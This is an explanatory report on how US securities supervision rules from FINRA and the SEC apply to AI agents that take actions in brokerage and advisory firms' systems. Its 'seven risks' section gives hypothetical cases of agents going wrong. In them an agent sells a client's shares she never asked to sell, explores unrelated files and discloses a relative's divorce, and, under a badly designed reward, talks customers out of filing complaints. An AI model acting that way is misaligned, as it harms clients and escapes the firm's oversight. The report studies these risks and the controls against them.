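# AI agents at broker-dealers and investment advisers: what regulators say about autonomy, system access and records

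## Who supervises brokers and advisers, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal on a user's behalf, across one or more systems. US brokerage and advisory firms have begun to try agents on work their employees do, such as answering customers' requests or checking trades for signs of manipulation. Securities law already requires the firms to supervise that work, but the rules predate AI agents and mostly describe one person overseeing another. Firms and regulators now have to work out what the same duties require when software does the work.

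### Brokers, advisers and the bodies that examine them

A broker-dealer trades securities, such as stocks and bonds, for its customers (as a broker), for itself (as a dealer) or both. An investment adviser is a firm or person that clients pay for advice on securities, and the legal term covers many wealth managers and portfolio managers. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a general obligation to act in their interest. A broker-dealer has a narrower obligation and must put a retail customer's interest ahead of its own when it recommends something to that customer. Many advisers are also brokers, according to FINRA's *Investment Advisers*.

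The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, oversees both broker-dealers and investment advisers. Broker-dealers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, not-for-profit self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members under federal law. A broker-dealer that sells securities to the public must register with the SEC and join FINRA, which makes it a "member firm". According to FINRA's guide for investors, its staff vet new firms, set qualifying exams for the people who work there, inspect the firms regularly, and can suspend or ban those who break the rules.

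FINRA is less independent than the term "self-regulatory" suggests. Most seats on its board go to public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, according to FINRA's *serving investors and members* (2024). The SEC also regularly examines FINRA. It inspects FINRA's main programmes and reviews how FINRA examined particular firms, as Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. FINRA oversees roughly 3,184 firms and more than 639,000 registered representatives, the licensed staff who deal with customers, according to SEC figures cited by Almazora.

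FINRA does not examine firms that are only investment advisers. The SEC or a state supervises them, depending mainly on their size. According to *Investment Adviser Registration*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, advisers with less than $100 million of client assets generally register with state regulators. An adviser may register with the SEC once it reaches $100 million and generally must do so above $110 million. Some advisers, such as those that advise mutual funds, must register with the SEC whatever their size.

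Examiners visit broker-dealers far more often than investment advisers. FINRA inspects each member firm at least every four years, and some every year, depending on risk. The SEC (2026) counts more than 34,000 registrants of all kinds, and it reaches a small share of advisers. The best available figures are second-hand, from a blog that cites the SEC's budget request. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) reports that examiners visited 13% of advisers in fiscal 2025, with estimates of 9% for 2026 and 11% for 2027. For broker-dealers the share was 53%, with about 45% expected in each of the next two years, though this includes examinations by FINRA and similar bodies. At 11% a year, the average adviser would see an SEC examiner about once in nine years, but the real intervals vary a lot because the SEC picks firms partly by risk. An advisory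 firm that starts using an agent today could easily run it for several years before anyone from outside looks at it.

### The duty to supervise

The central rule for broker-dealers is FINRA's *3110. Supervision*. It requires each member firm to supervise its "associated persons", roughly the people who work in its securities business, through a system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must put its procedures in writing, designate a registered principal (a manager with a supervisory licence) for each type of business that requires registration, and assign every registered employee a supervisor. A principal must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision.

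FINRA's *Supervision*, a summary of the rule, says the written procedures should describe who carries out each review, what that person does, how often, and how the firm documents it. A companion rule requires the firm to test those procedures at least once a year, and another requires its chief executive to certify annually that the firm has processes for maintaining and testing them.

Advisers have a shorter rule. The SEC set it out in SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, a release of 2003, and it now stands as Rule 206(4)-7 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It covers advisers that have registered with the SEC or ought to have, as its opening words in the Code of Federal Regulations state, so it does not reach the smaller firms that properly register only with a state. The operative text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance procedures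 and practices*, makes it unlawful for such a firm to give advice unless it does the following:

- adopts and implements written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act;
- reviews, at least once a year, whether those policies are adequate and whether they work in practice;
- names a chief compliance officer to administer them.

Rule 206(4)-7 does not require a registered principal or a review of each transaction. Its text also does not require the adviser to document the annual review in writing. The SEC added that requirement in 2023, but a federal court vacated it along with a larger set of rules on private funds. The SEC's *Private Fund Advisers; Documentation of Registered Investment Adviser Compliance Reviews* (2024) removed the vacated text from the Code of Federal Regulations.

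Both rules require a firm's system to be "reasonably designed", which does not mean it must prevent every error. If a clerk once mistypes an address, that does not by itself show that the firm failed to supervise, but a firm with no procedure for checking address changes has a problem even if every change so far has been correct.

What counts as reasonable depends on the firm. The notes to Rule 3110 require it to consider its size and structure, the complexity of its products, the volume of its business, the disciplinary history of its staff and any "red flags" (signs of irregularity or misconduct). The notes also let a firm concentrate on its riskiest transactions instead of reviewing each one in detail, provided its method yields enough information to show where the risks lie. For emails and letters, they specify that "[m]erely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Having good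 written procedures does not by itself satisfy either rule, since a broker-dealer must also enforce its procedures and an adviser must implement its policies.

Neither text mentions AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its December 2025 annual oversight report, treats agents as a branch of generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content. In FINRA's view, the rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The chapter ties the standard to the firm's own business. A firm that uses generative AI in its supervisory system, for instance to screen emails, may also need to consider the model's accuracy and reliability.

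### How an agent differs from a chatbot or a script

FINRA defines agents as systems that can complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf. They can plan, make decisions and take action "without predefined rules or logic programming". A chatbot, by contrast, interprets a request and produces text, but a person has to act on that text. Fixed-rule automation does act in a firm's systems, but it follows rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as sending any withdrawal above a certain sum to a supervisor. In an agent, the model chooses a step, uses the firm's systems to carry it out, and then uses the result to choose the next one.

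Take an ordinary request. A client emails a brokerage firm to say that she has moved, and asks it to change her address and send $15,000 to her new bank account. An agent with access to the relevant systems might handle the email like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the email and finds two requests in it | Reads |
| 2 | Looks up the client's account, address on file, cash balance and bank details | Reads |
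| 3 | Judges whether the email is genuine and whether the new bank account is hers | Decides |
| 4 | Settles the order of work, and whether to ask the client or an employee first | Decides |
| 5 | Writes the new address into the customer record | Acts |
| 6 | Enters the transfer in the payment system | Acts |
| 7 | Emails the client that both jobs are complete | Acts |

A chatbot could summarise the email and draft the reply, but an employee would have to do everything in between. A script could carry out steps 5 and 6 if the client filled in a web form, but always in the order its programmer chose. Steps 3 and 4 are new because nobody at the firm wrote down in advance how this particular email should be handled.

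The order of these steps matters. If a thief has got into the client's mailbox, and the agent updates her contact details before using them to ask for confirmation, the request goes to the thief, who can approve the theft. FINRA has seen a notable increase over the past year in schemes that take over customers' accounts with stolen credentials, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

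Rule 3110 already addresses this danger. A firm's procedures must include customer confirmation, notification or follow-up that it can document, for every address change it processes and for transfers of money out of an account. A firm that uses a script can point to the line of code that sends the notice, but a firm that uses an agent has to show either that the agent sends the notice every time or that another system holds the money until the notice has gone out. The second is much easier to show. The separate rules on customers' personal data also apply at step 2, because the agent has read the client's file before it decides anything.

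### What firms are doing with agents

FINRA's staff have been asking member firms about agents. In January 2026 its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, sorted the answers into six types:

- conversational agents, which work out from text or speech what someone wants and carry it out across several systems;
- software development agents, which write, test and debug code and look after computing infrastructure;
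- fraud detection and prevention agents, which run routine fraud checks and escalate suspicious cases faster;
- trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents, which monitor alerts and trading for insider dealing, manipulation and other prohibited practices;
- process automation and optimisation agents, which run and adapt business workflows across systems;
- trade execution agents, which analyse the market, generate strategies and carry out trades.

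The address-change agent would combine the conversational and process automation types. Ruppert presents the list as things the industry is beginning to explore and gives no numbers, so the list is not evidence that trade execution agents are in wide use.

The list also does not quite fit the definition. Ruppert writes that agents complete tasks "without human intervention", yet describes surveillance and trade execution agents as working under varying levels of human oversight, and process automation agents as deciding "within defined parameters". Autonomy evidently comes in degrees, so a supervisor learns little from the label "agent". It matters more what the software can access and what it can do there before a person checks.

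The latest adoption figure comes from FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026. Almazora reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier. With about 3,184 member firms, that would be some 800. The number running agents is presumably well below that, because the figure covers all generative AI, and a year earlier FINRA found that the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them, which doesn't require an agent. A two-person brokerage also counts the same as a national one, so the figure is a poor guide to how many customers the tools affect.

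### Supervising something that is not a person

Much of Rule 3110 makes sense only for human beings. A firm must investigate the good character, qualifications and experience of anyone it wants to register, and its registered staff must attend a compliance meeting every year. An agent has no licence and no character to investigate. The rule still covers an agent's work, because the firm must also have procedures for the types of business it engages in, and those apply to a cash transfer whether a person or an agent enters it. But the firm loses the assurance that comes with a qualified employee. Ruppert notes that agents lack tacit knowledge, the unwritten sense of a job that people pick up by doing it. For example, an experienced clerk may hesitate when an elderly client suddenly empties an account, even if no procedure requires it.

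Another gap is that FINRA cannot discipline an AI agent as it can a representative. It can suspend or bar a person, and that threat presumably keeps some people honest. The firm can switch the agent off or rewrite its instructions, but any penalty falls on the firm and its supervisors, who may never have seen the decision that caused the problem.

An AI agent can also repeat a mistake many times before a supervisor reviews its work. A supervisor who samples a representative's emails every week may catch a bad habit after a few dozen messages. An agent that has misunderstood the procedure for address changes could mishandle every request that comes in overnight, and a weekly sample would find the problem only after money had left clients' accounts. However, if someone checks soon enough, a repeated fault in one system may be easier to spot and permanently fix than the separate habits of forty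 employees.

The hardest part of supervising an agent is probably finding out why it acted. A supervisor can ask a representative why he sent the money and check his answer against the file. FINRA warns that an agent's complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an outcome difficult to trace or explain, and Ruppert adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. In the address example, the firm's systems might well show that the address changed at 10:02 and the cash left at 10:03, but not necessarily why the agent took the email to be genuine, which a principal reviewing the transfer would want to know first.

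## FINRA's position: existing rules apply and firms choose the controls

FINRA has responded to these difficulties by continuing to apply its existing rules and publishing guidance on what firms might do about AI. The argument for this approach is that rules that mention no technology don't go out of date, and that firms know their own business better than a regulator does. Still, the guidance has become much more specific since 2024. In the latest version, from December 2026, FINRA names particular systems that it suggests firms keep agents out of.

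### Why FINRA does not write a rule for each tool

The policy goes back to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), a short reminder to member firms about generative AI. FINRA wrote that it intends its rules to be technology-neutral, meaning they apply in the same way whatever tool a firm uses.

The notice is a fair argument for that policy. FINRA had in mind tools that summarise documents, answer employees' questions and help to review emails, and it did not mention agents. A rule on AI based on those concerns in mid-2024 would have been about text, and FINRA would have had to amend it once firms began to let models act in their systems. Rule 3110 needed no amendment, since a firm already had to confirm or follow up a change of address with the customer and still has to when an agent makes the change.

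Neutrality also means that a firm does not reduce its duties by handing a task to software. FINRA applies its rules to tools a firm builds, tools it buys, and AI features embedded in products it already has. Embedded features are easy to overlook because a vendor might add one in a routine update, such as an AI assistant in a firm's customer database. The firm would then have to supervise AI it never decided to adopt.

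Letting firms choose the controls fits Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. Agents also differ from each other at least as much as firms do. A two-person brokerage might use an agent to draft notes of client meetings, while a national one might use an agent to handle thousands of withdrawals a day. If FINRA required a principal to approve everything an agent does, the small firm would spend its time approving meeting notes, but a rule mild enough for meeting notes would leave the withdrawals badly protected.

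The weakness of this position is that a firm can know that a rule applies without knowing how to comply with it. FINRA partly concedes this. In the notice, it said that generative AI could affect "virtually every area" of a firm's obligations, promised to consider guidance on particular uses, and invited suggestions for modernising its rules.

### From a general reminder to named systems

FINRA wrote little about controls in its 2024 notice beyond one passage. It said that if a firm uses generative AI in its supervisory system, for instance to review emails, the firm's policies "should address" technology governance. This includes data privacy and integrity, model reliability and accuracy, and model risk management (testing and controlling the models a business relies on). FINRA added that firms should evaluate any tool before deploying it.

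FINRA returned to AI in its annual oversight report of 28 January 2025, which Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes. The report covered AI in a box within *Third-Party Risk Landscape*, a chapter on vendors, because most firms were trying out vendors' tools and, in FINRA's view, "proceeding cautiously". AI did not yet have its own chapter. The main worry was that employees would type customers' personal data or the firm's own secrets into a prompt. FINRA suggested contract terms to keep sensitive data out of a vendor's open-source AI tool, and a check of default settings, such as whether to disable a chat feature. This is sensible advice for tools that respond to prompts, but it does not address agents.

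FINRA published its next report on 9 December 2025, earlier than usual because firms had said they use it to plan their compliance work for the year. Generative AI now had its own chapter, and Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time. FINRA also softened one piece of advice, writing that the policies of a firm relying on generative AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, whereas the 2024 notice had said they "should address" these. FINRA did not explain the change. It listed the 2024 notice as a resource without withdrawing any of it, so a compliance officer who reads both will find stronger advice in the notice than in the report.

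Greg Ruppert's post on agents followed on 27 January 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). He repeated the risks from the December report, added the six types of agent, and wrote that agents were moving "from conceptual discussion into early practical deployment". The post contains no new controls; those came in the 2027 report of 7 December 2026.

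### The seven risks

FINRA listed seven risks of agents in the December 2025 report. It described each in one sentence and gave no examples, but ordinary brokerage work has many examples.

FINRA uses "autonomy" to mean that an agent acts without a person validating or approving what it does. Suppose a customer buys shares on margin, meaning partly with money borrowed from the firm. The shares fall, the firm asks her for more cash, and she wires it. An agent monitoring the account finds no cash at the deadline and sells her shares ten minutes before the wire arrives. The firm may well have been within its rights, but an employee might have phoned her first. If the price has since risen, the firm can restore her position only by paying the difference.

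An agent may also exceed what FINRA calls the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", which covers both what a user is allowed to do and what the user meant. If the client who wants $15,000 sent to her new bank has only $9,000 in cash, an agent with access to the trading system might sell $6,000 of her shares to make up the difference. She did not ask for a sale, so the agent would have gone beyond what she intended. If the employee running it has no licence to take orders, it would also have done something he was not allowed to do himself. The systems would still have accepted the order because the agent's login allowed it, even though the agent was not authorised to place it. Ruppert points out that an agent in the ordinary sense is someone authorised to act for a person or organisation.

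The harm from poor auditability appears late. Suppose a surveillance agent reviews 400 alerts about suspicious trades overnight and closes 390, and a year later one of the closed alerts turns out to have involved insider dealing. An examiner asks why the firm closed it. The agent had compared the trade with news reports, the customer's past trading and dozens of earlier alerts, and any of these could have led it to close the alert.

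FINRA warns that agents may "unintentionally store, explore, disclose or misuse" sensitive information. The word "explore" matters because an agent can search for information itself, while a chatbot generally works with the documents someone gives it. For example, a representative might ask an agent to prepare her for a client meeting. The agent searches the firm's shared files, opens those of the client's brother, who is also a customer, and mentions the brother's divorce in the briefing. If she forwards the briefing to the client, the firm has a privacy problem even though nobody hacked it, and it may have to consider whether it must notify the brother. As FINRA (2025) explains, the SEC's amended privacy rule, Regulation S-P, requires procedures for notifying people when someone has probably accessed or used their sensitive information without authorisation. Smaller firms had until 3 June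 2026 to comply.

General-purpose agents can also lack industry knowledge. Suppose a customer asks her broker to move her individual retirement account to another firm. An experienced operations clerk would know to ask whether she wants a direct transfer or a payment to herself, but an agent that knows little about US tax might pay her the money to deposit at the new firm. A direct transfer between the firms has no tax consequences, while a payment to her generally counts as a taxable withdrawal unless she deposits the money in another retirement account within 60 days.

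The sixth risk concerns reward functions, the scores developers use to encourage some kinds of behaviour in a model and discourage others. FINRA is concerned that a badly designed score could lead an agent to optimise for something that harms investors, firms or markets. For instance, a customer-service agent rewarded for settling problems without passing them to an employee could learn to talk customers out of making written complaints, which a brokerage has to keep on file. This would improve the firm's figures but leave customers worse off. Of the seven risks, this is probably the hardest for a firm to check, because a brokerage that buys its agent from a vendor may never see how the vendor trained it.

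Finally, FINRA reminds firms that agents share the general problems of generative AI: bias, privacy failures and hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact. FINRA counts outdated training data as a source of bias. For example, US share trades have settled in one business day instead of two since May 2024. An agent trained on older data might tell a customer who buys shares on Monday that her payment is due on Wednesday, when the firm needs it on Tuesday.

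A chatbot could make that mistake too, but an agent would go on to schedule the payment. According to Almazora, FINRA added the concern in its 2027 report that agents can compound hallucinated errors. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete the seven-step address and transfer request without any error about 93% of the time (0.99⁷), so roughly one request in fifteen will contain a mistake. Real steps are not independent. A later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, but an agent can also read the wrong account number at step 2 and then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong account.

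The seven risks are forecasts, since the generative AI chapter of the annual report has no "Findings", the standard heading for failures that FINRA's staff have come across at firms. Under that heading in the chapter on outside business activities, for example, FINRA describes firms that approved employees' private securities deals without adequately considering how to supervise them. FINRA does not rank the seven risks or say how often any of them has happened. They also overlap, since the unwanted share sale is a failure of autonomy as much as of authority. All seven describe an agent going wrong by itself. Elsewhere in the chapter, FINRA asks firms to consider the cybersecurity risks of their own generative AI, but the list has no separate entry for an outsider who deliberately misleads an agent.

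### What FINRA suggests firms do

Most of the practices in the December 2025 report apply to generative AI in general. FINRA suggests a formal process for approving new uses, with both business and technology experts involved, followed by robust testing of the model. Once the tool is running, firms may want to monitor its prompts and outputs, and FINRA gives some examples of how:

- storing prompt and output logs, so that the firm can work out what went wrong and who was responsible;
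- tracking which model version was in use and when, which would let a firm that finds a fault identify the customers it affected;
- having people review the model's outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias.

These suit a chatbot better than an agent. For the client who moved house, a log of prompts and outputs might contain her email and the reply telling her that both jobs were complete. It might not show what the agent entered in the payment system between the two, which is the step that moved the money.

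FINRA does treat agents separately. It writes that they may call for supervisory processes specific to the type and scope of the agent. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor the agent's access to systems and its handling of data, where to put a human in the loop (a person who checks or approves its work), how to track its actions and decisions, and how to limit what it can do. These are the right subjects, but in the December 2025 agents section FINRA only raised them as questions and did not answer them.

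FINRA gave a partial answer in the report's chapter on vendors. It listed access controls that enforce least privilege among the technology practices it had observed at member firms. Under least privilege, each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. FINRA said these controls should cover "human and non-human accounts". A non-human account is a login that belongs to software, and an agent would normally work through one. This was the report's most concrete advice on limiting an agent's access, but it did not mention agents, and a compliance officer who turned straight to the AI pages would have missed it.

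The 2027 report is more direct. Almazora gives four examples from the practices that FINRA now suggests, and most of the earlier questions have a counterpart among them:

| What FINRA asked firms to consider in December 2025 | What FINRA suggested in December 2026, as Almazora reports it |
|---|---|
| How to monitor access to systems and handling of data | Narrow system access |
| Where to put a human in the loop | No direct counterpart among the four |
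| How to track actions and decisions | Detailed activity logs |
| How to limit behaviour, actions or decisions | No reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems; clear authority to shut the agent down |

Keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems is by far the biggest change. It would stop the address-change agent after step 4. The agent could still read the client's email, look up her account and judge whether the request was genuine, but an employee would have to enter the new address and send the money. The restriction therefore requires an employee to take part without FINRA having to specify at which step. It would also have prevented the unwanted share sale and the early sale in the margin account. It would not have helped with the brother's divorce or the wrongly closed alert, where the agent only needed to read files and write a conclusion.

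FINRA describes the appeal of agents as more automation at a potentially lower cost, but much of that benefit disappears if an employee has to retype what the agent has decided. This hardly matters to a firm that handles ten address changes a week, but one that handles thousands will be tempted to give the agent access after all.

Shutting down an agent depends on people as much as software. If an agent starts mishandling requests at 2 a.m., someone on duty has to be allowed to stop it without first finding a senior manager. That person also needs to know which tasks the agent left unfinished, such as a new address it saved before anyone had confirmed it with the client.

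### The problem of agents that trade

Ruppert listed trade execution agents among the types firms were beginning to explore a little over ten months before FINRA suggested keeping agents out of trading systems. Because an agent needs some access to a trading system to execute a trade, a firm that followed the suggestion strictly could not use this type at all. It could use process automation agents only for work that did not end in a payment or a change to an account. Surveillance and fraud detection agents fit the suggestion much better because they can do most of their work by reading data and passing suspicious cases to a person.

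FINRA has not technically contradicted itself, because Ruppert was describing what firms were exploring, and his post carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. But he also wrote that agents would probably take on "increasingly complex and sensitive functions" as they improve, which is hard to reconcile with permanently keeping them away from money and orders.

One way to reconcile the two is to have the agent propose an order and a separate program with fixed limits on size and price, or a person, decide whether to send it. The agent then has no direct access to the trading system, but if the program approves nearly everything, the agent is in effect placing the trades itself. Brokers already run conventional trading algorithms behind automatic limits of this kind.

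Alternatively, FINRA may mean the restriction as a starting point for agents whose work does not require such access. An agent that writes meeting notes should not be able to sell shares, and a firm that gave it a broad login for convenience would be making a clear mistake. This seems the most sensible reading, but Almazora mentions no exception for agents whose job is to trade. On this reading, the suggestion also helps least with agents that trade or make payments, which can lose a customer's money fastest.

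### What a small firm can do with "may want to consider"

The main objection to FINRA's approach is that it gives small firms very little guidance. Suppose a brokerage with six employees has bought an agent to help with account paperwork. Its compliance officer, who also has other jobs, reads in the December 2025 report that firms "may want to consider" robust testing, and that for agents the considerations "may include" how to track actions and decisions. She cannot tell from this how much testing is enough, or whether the log that came with the product is adequate. The argument that a firm knows its own business best does not help her much either, because she knows the business very well but not how the agent behaves, which the vendor or FINRA may understand better.

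There is some tension in FINRA's position. It maintains that its rules apply to AI as they would to any other tool, but it also suggests that firms consider whether the autonomy of agents raises "novel regulatory, supervisory or operational considerations". If it does, firms cannot rely only on how they handled earlier tools.

Lawyers have filled some of the gap, usually by reading the December 2025 report as firmer than it is. DLA Piper (2025) took it to indicate that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, some adapted quality-control testing, or both. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) called human monitoring of outputs "essential". Goodwin (2026) described FINRA's report as a key signal of where the regulator will direct its resources in the coming round of examinations. This is all reasonable advice for a cautious client, but in the report's introduction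 FINRA tells readers not to infer that it requires any practice beyond existing rules. FINRA adds that some of the content may not be relevant to a given firm because of its size or business model.

A large firm can pay for the missing detail. In early 2025, for example, Debevoise advised firms to sort their uses of generative AI into low-risk uses that need no robust compliance review, prohibited uses, and all others, which the firm should assess and track. It gave a chatbot that provides investment advice without human review as an example of a use to prohibit. This is far more usable than anything in the FINRA report Debevoise was commenting on. Debevoise published its advice, so the six-person firm can read it too, but someone there still has to turn it into written procedures.

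FINRA encourages firms to bring their questions to it. Under the 2024 notice, a firm that finds a rule ambiguous can formally request an interpretation, and it can raise AI questions at any time with its Risk Monitoring Analyst, its regular contact on FINRA's staff. Ruppert repeated the invitation for AI agents. He promised that FINRA would share what it learns where possible, and wrote that the dialogue "will inform future guidance".

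FINRA has kept at least part of that promise. Its staff spoke to many firms about agents, Ruppert published what they heard, and within a year of posing its four questions FINRA had suggested practices that partly answer most of them. But the share of firms reporting generative AI tools doubled over roughly the same year, so a number of them must have chosen their controls before the more specific advice existed. Private dialogue is also limited, because an answer from an analyst helps only one firm, and a small firm may be reluctant to tell its regulator that it is unsure how to supervise something it already uses.

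The 2027 practices are an improvement for the six-person firm, mostly because it can turn them into questions for a vendor. The firm can ask whether the agent can do the paperwork without access to trading, payments or account changes, whether it keeps a detailed activity log that the firm can read, and who can switch it off and how quickly. A compliance officer with no technical training can ask these questions before signing the contract, and she should be wary of a vendor who cannot answer them.

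## The SEC's position: general principles, tested in examinations

A small investment adviser could ask a vendor the same questions, but FINRA's suggestions are not addressed to advisers. Advisers answer to the SEC or, if they are small enough, to a state. The SEC's leaders have preferred general duties to detailed instructions about AI, so an adviser has to work out what those duties mean for an AI agent, and SEC examiners may review its conclusions years later.

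### What an adviser already owes its clients

The fiduciary duty has two parts. Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of her circumstances. Under the duty of loyalty, it must not put its own interest ahead of hers and must disclose conflicts fully enough for her to give informed consent. Both duties apply whether an employee or an AI agent does the work.

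Suppose an adviser uses an agent to rebalance portfolios. A client has $500,000, split between an ordinary account and a retirement account, and wants 60% of it in shares. After a good year shares make up 70%, so the agent sells $50,000 of them in the ordinary account and buys bonds. She had paid $10,000 for those shares, so at a 15% tax rate she owes $6,000 on the gain. The agent could have made the same switch inside the retirement account without her owing any tax on the sale. The agent met its target, but the adviser may have breached its duty of care because it managed both accounts and gave the agent a target that ignored tax.

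The duty of loyalty matters if the agent then buys a bond fund that pays the adviser a fee when a cheaper one was available. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if the agent chose from a list of funds that the firm's sales staff drew up years ago.

The compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, also requires written policies and an annual review. An examiner looking at this client's account could ask whether the firm's rebalancing policy covers tax, and whether anyone tested the agent against that policy. So existing law handles the case reasonably well without mentioning AI, but it does not specify how many of the agent's trades the firm should check or whether someone should approve them first.

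### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023, under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed a rule for this kind of technology, addressing conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". It would have covered broker-dealers and advisers that used technology to predict or steer investment behaviour or outcomes in their dealings with investors. A firm would have had to look for conflicts in each use and then eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any that put its interest ahead of the investor's. It would also have needed written policies and records of what it found.

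In the bond fund example, an adviser can generally deal with the conflict today by explaining it to the client and getting her consent. Under the proposal, disclosure alone would not have been enough, and the firm would have had to stop the fee from influencing the agent's choice.

Critics mainly objected that the proposal covered too much. At an SEC roundtable on AI in March 2025, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw (2025) recalled criticism that the proposal defined covered technology too broadly and overlapped with duties firms already had. Brian Daly, then a lawyer in private practice, had made a similar point about the definition in an opinion piece whose headline called the plan "already outdated", according to Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Op-Ed in Bloomberg Law* (2024). He now runs the SEC division responsible for advisers.

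Commissioner Hester Peirce (2025), who had criticised the proposal when it came out, asked at the same roundtable how the SEC could keep any AI rules from quickly becoming outdated and avoid letting the worst cases of misuse define them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The objection about breadth seems right. A definition based on predicting or guiding investment outcomes can cover a great deal of ordinary financial software, and a firm would have had to review all of it for conflicts. Crenshaw remarked that no two people she asked in the industry seemed to define AI the same way, which suggests that a narrower definition would also have been hard to write. The objection about overlap is weaker because the proposal would have required more than disclosure.

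For agents, however, the withdrawal removed less than it might appear to, because the proposal was about conflicts of interest. An agent with no such conflict can still send a client's money to a thief or sell the wrong shares, and a firm could have complied fully with the proposal while giving its agent far too much access.

### Atkins's case against prescriptive rules

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman since 2025, has argued for leaving the general duties as they are. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), a speech given at a technology conference in May, he placed AI in a long line of tools, from the telegraph to the electronic order book, that each seemed at first to need a wholly new system of safeguards. He accepted that AI's scale is new and named three dangers: opaque models make it harder to understand how decisions are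 reached and by whom, errors could spread very fast if many firms use the same tools, and criminals who gain access to such systems could do more harm.

His answer is to hold firms responsible for results. A firm is accountable for what its AI tools do and must tell investors how it uses them. The SEC will not tell firms which models to use or "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow".

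FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports Atkins as saying that firms should expect scrutiny of model governance, transparency and explainability. The published text of the speech contains no such statement. It does contain the warning about opaque models and the duty to inform investors, so the summary is a fair guess at where his principles lead. But it is not a reliable list for compliance officers of what he has promised to check.

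Atkins's best evidence is the history of electronic trading systems, which grew quickly in the 1990s and did not fit the SEC's existing categories. The SEC first dealt with them through individual no-action letters, in which its staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against a particular plan. Only later did it write Regulation ATS, which let such systems operate under the rules for broker-dealers instead of those for full stock exchanges. Atkins presents this as a success for patience, and it probably was. But since the SEC did eventually write a rule, the example supports waiting until a technology has settled down, not avoiding rules altogether.

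Atkins's argument is also much stronger against rules that name a specific technology than against rules that don't. A rule that named an approved model would be out of date within months, but a rule that an agent must not be able to move client money without a second check could last for decades. FINRA's suggestion about trading and payment systems names no technology either, and Atkins's speech doesn't explain why the SEC could not say something similar to advisers.

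His best-known line on the subject, that "[p]rescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology", comes from an earlier speech, given in March 2026, about what public companies should tell their shareholders about AI (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, 2026). An SEC advisory committee had been considering whether to recommend that companies be required to define AI, report how they deploy it and describe how their boards oversee it. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), Atkins rejected the idea because companies must already report anything material, meaning anything a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to advisers, because a shareholder is deciding whether to buy a stock, while an adviser's client has already handed over her savings and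 may never ask what software is managing them.

The March speech also covers the SEC's own use of AI to help choose firms to examine and to detect possible misconduct. Atkins said that human involvement is "imperative" at every stage of the agency's risk assessment programme, because an algorithm can find a pattern but cannot weigh credibility or assess intent. He added that AI must never be the only basis for an enforcement action. Part of his reason is due process, which binds a government agency in a way it does not bind a private firm. But an agent deciding whether a client's email is genuine is also weighing credibility, and Atkins has set no comparable standard for advisers.

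All of this carries a disclaimer that the views are the chairman's own, but in practice they count for more than they once did because the commission now has only two members. Peirce's resignation took effect on 2 October 2026, leaving Atkins and Mark Uyeda, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

Much of the industry agrees with him. He gave the March speech at a roundtable held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. Many participants wanted principles-based rules that focus on outcomes, according to the official summary (FSOC, 2026). Some asked regulators to modernise their human-in-the-loop expectations for agents. The summary does not record whether they wanted less human review or clearer instructions about it, and large and small firms might well differ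 on this.

Advisers that want more structure can use the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury backed in February 2026.

### Daly on agents that talk to investors

Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has been more specific about agents than Atkins. Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026) summarises his presentation on 3 February 2026 to the Investment Company Institute, the trade body for funds. He asked his audience to imagine that investors could question an AI agent supplied by a fund or an adviser instead of reading 200 pages of disclosure, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026).

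The agent would draw on all of a fund's offering documents to answer questions in plain English about fees, strategy, conflicts or how to withdraw money. This would appeal to investors, since very few people read 200 pages before investing. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall, 2026) reports that Daly listed three questions such a tool would raise, which he called solvable but did not answer: whether its answers would count as marketing, whether it would have to register as an investment adviser, and how anyone would supervise it.

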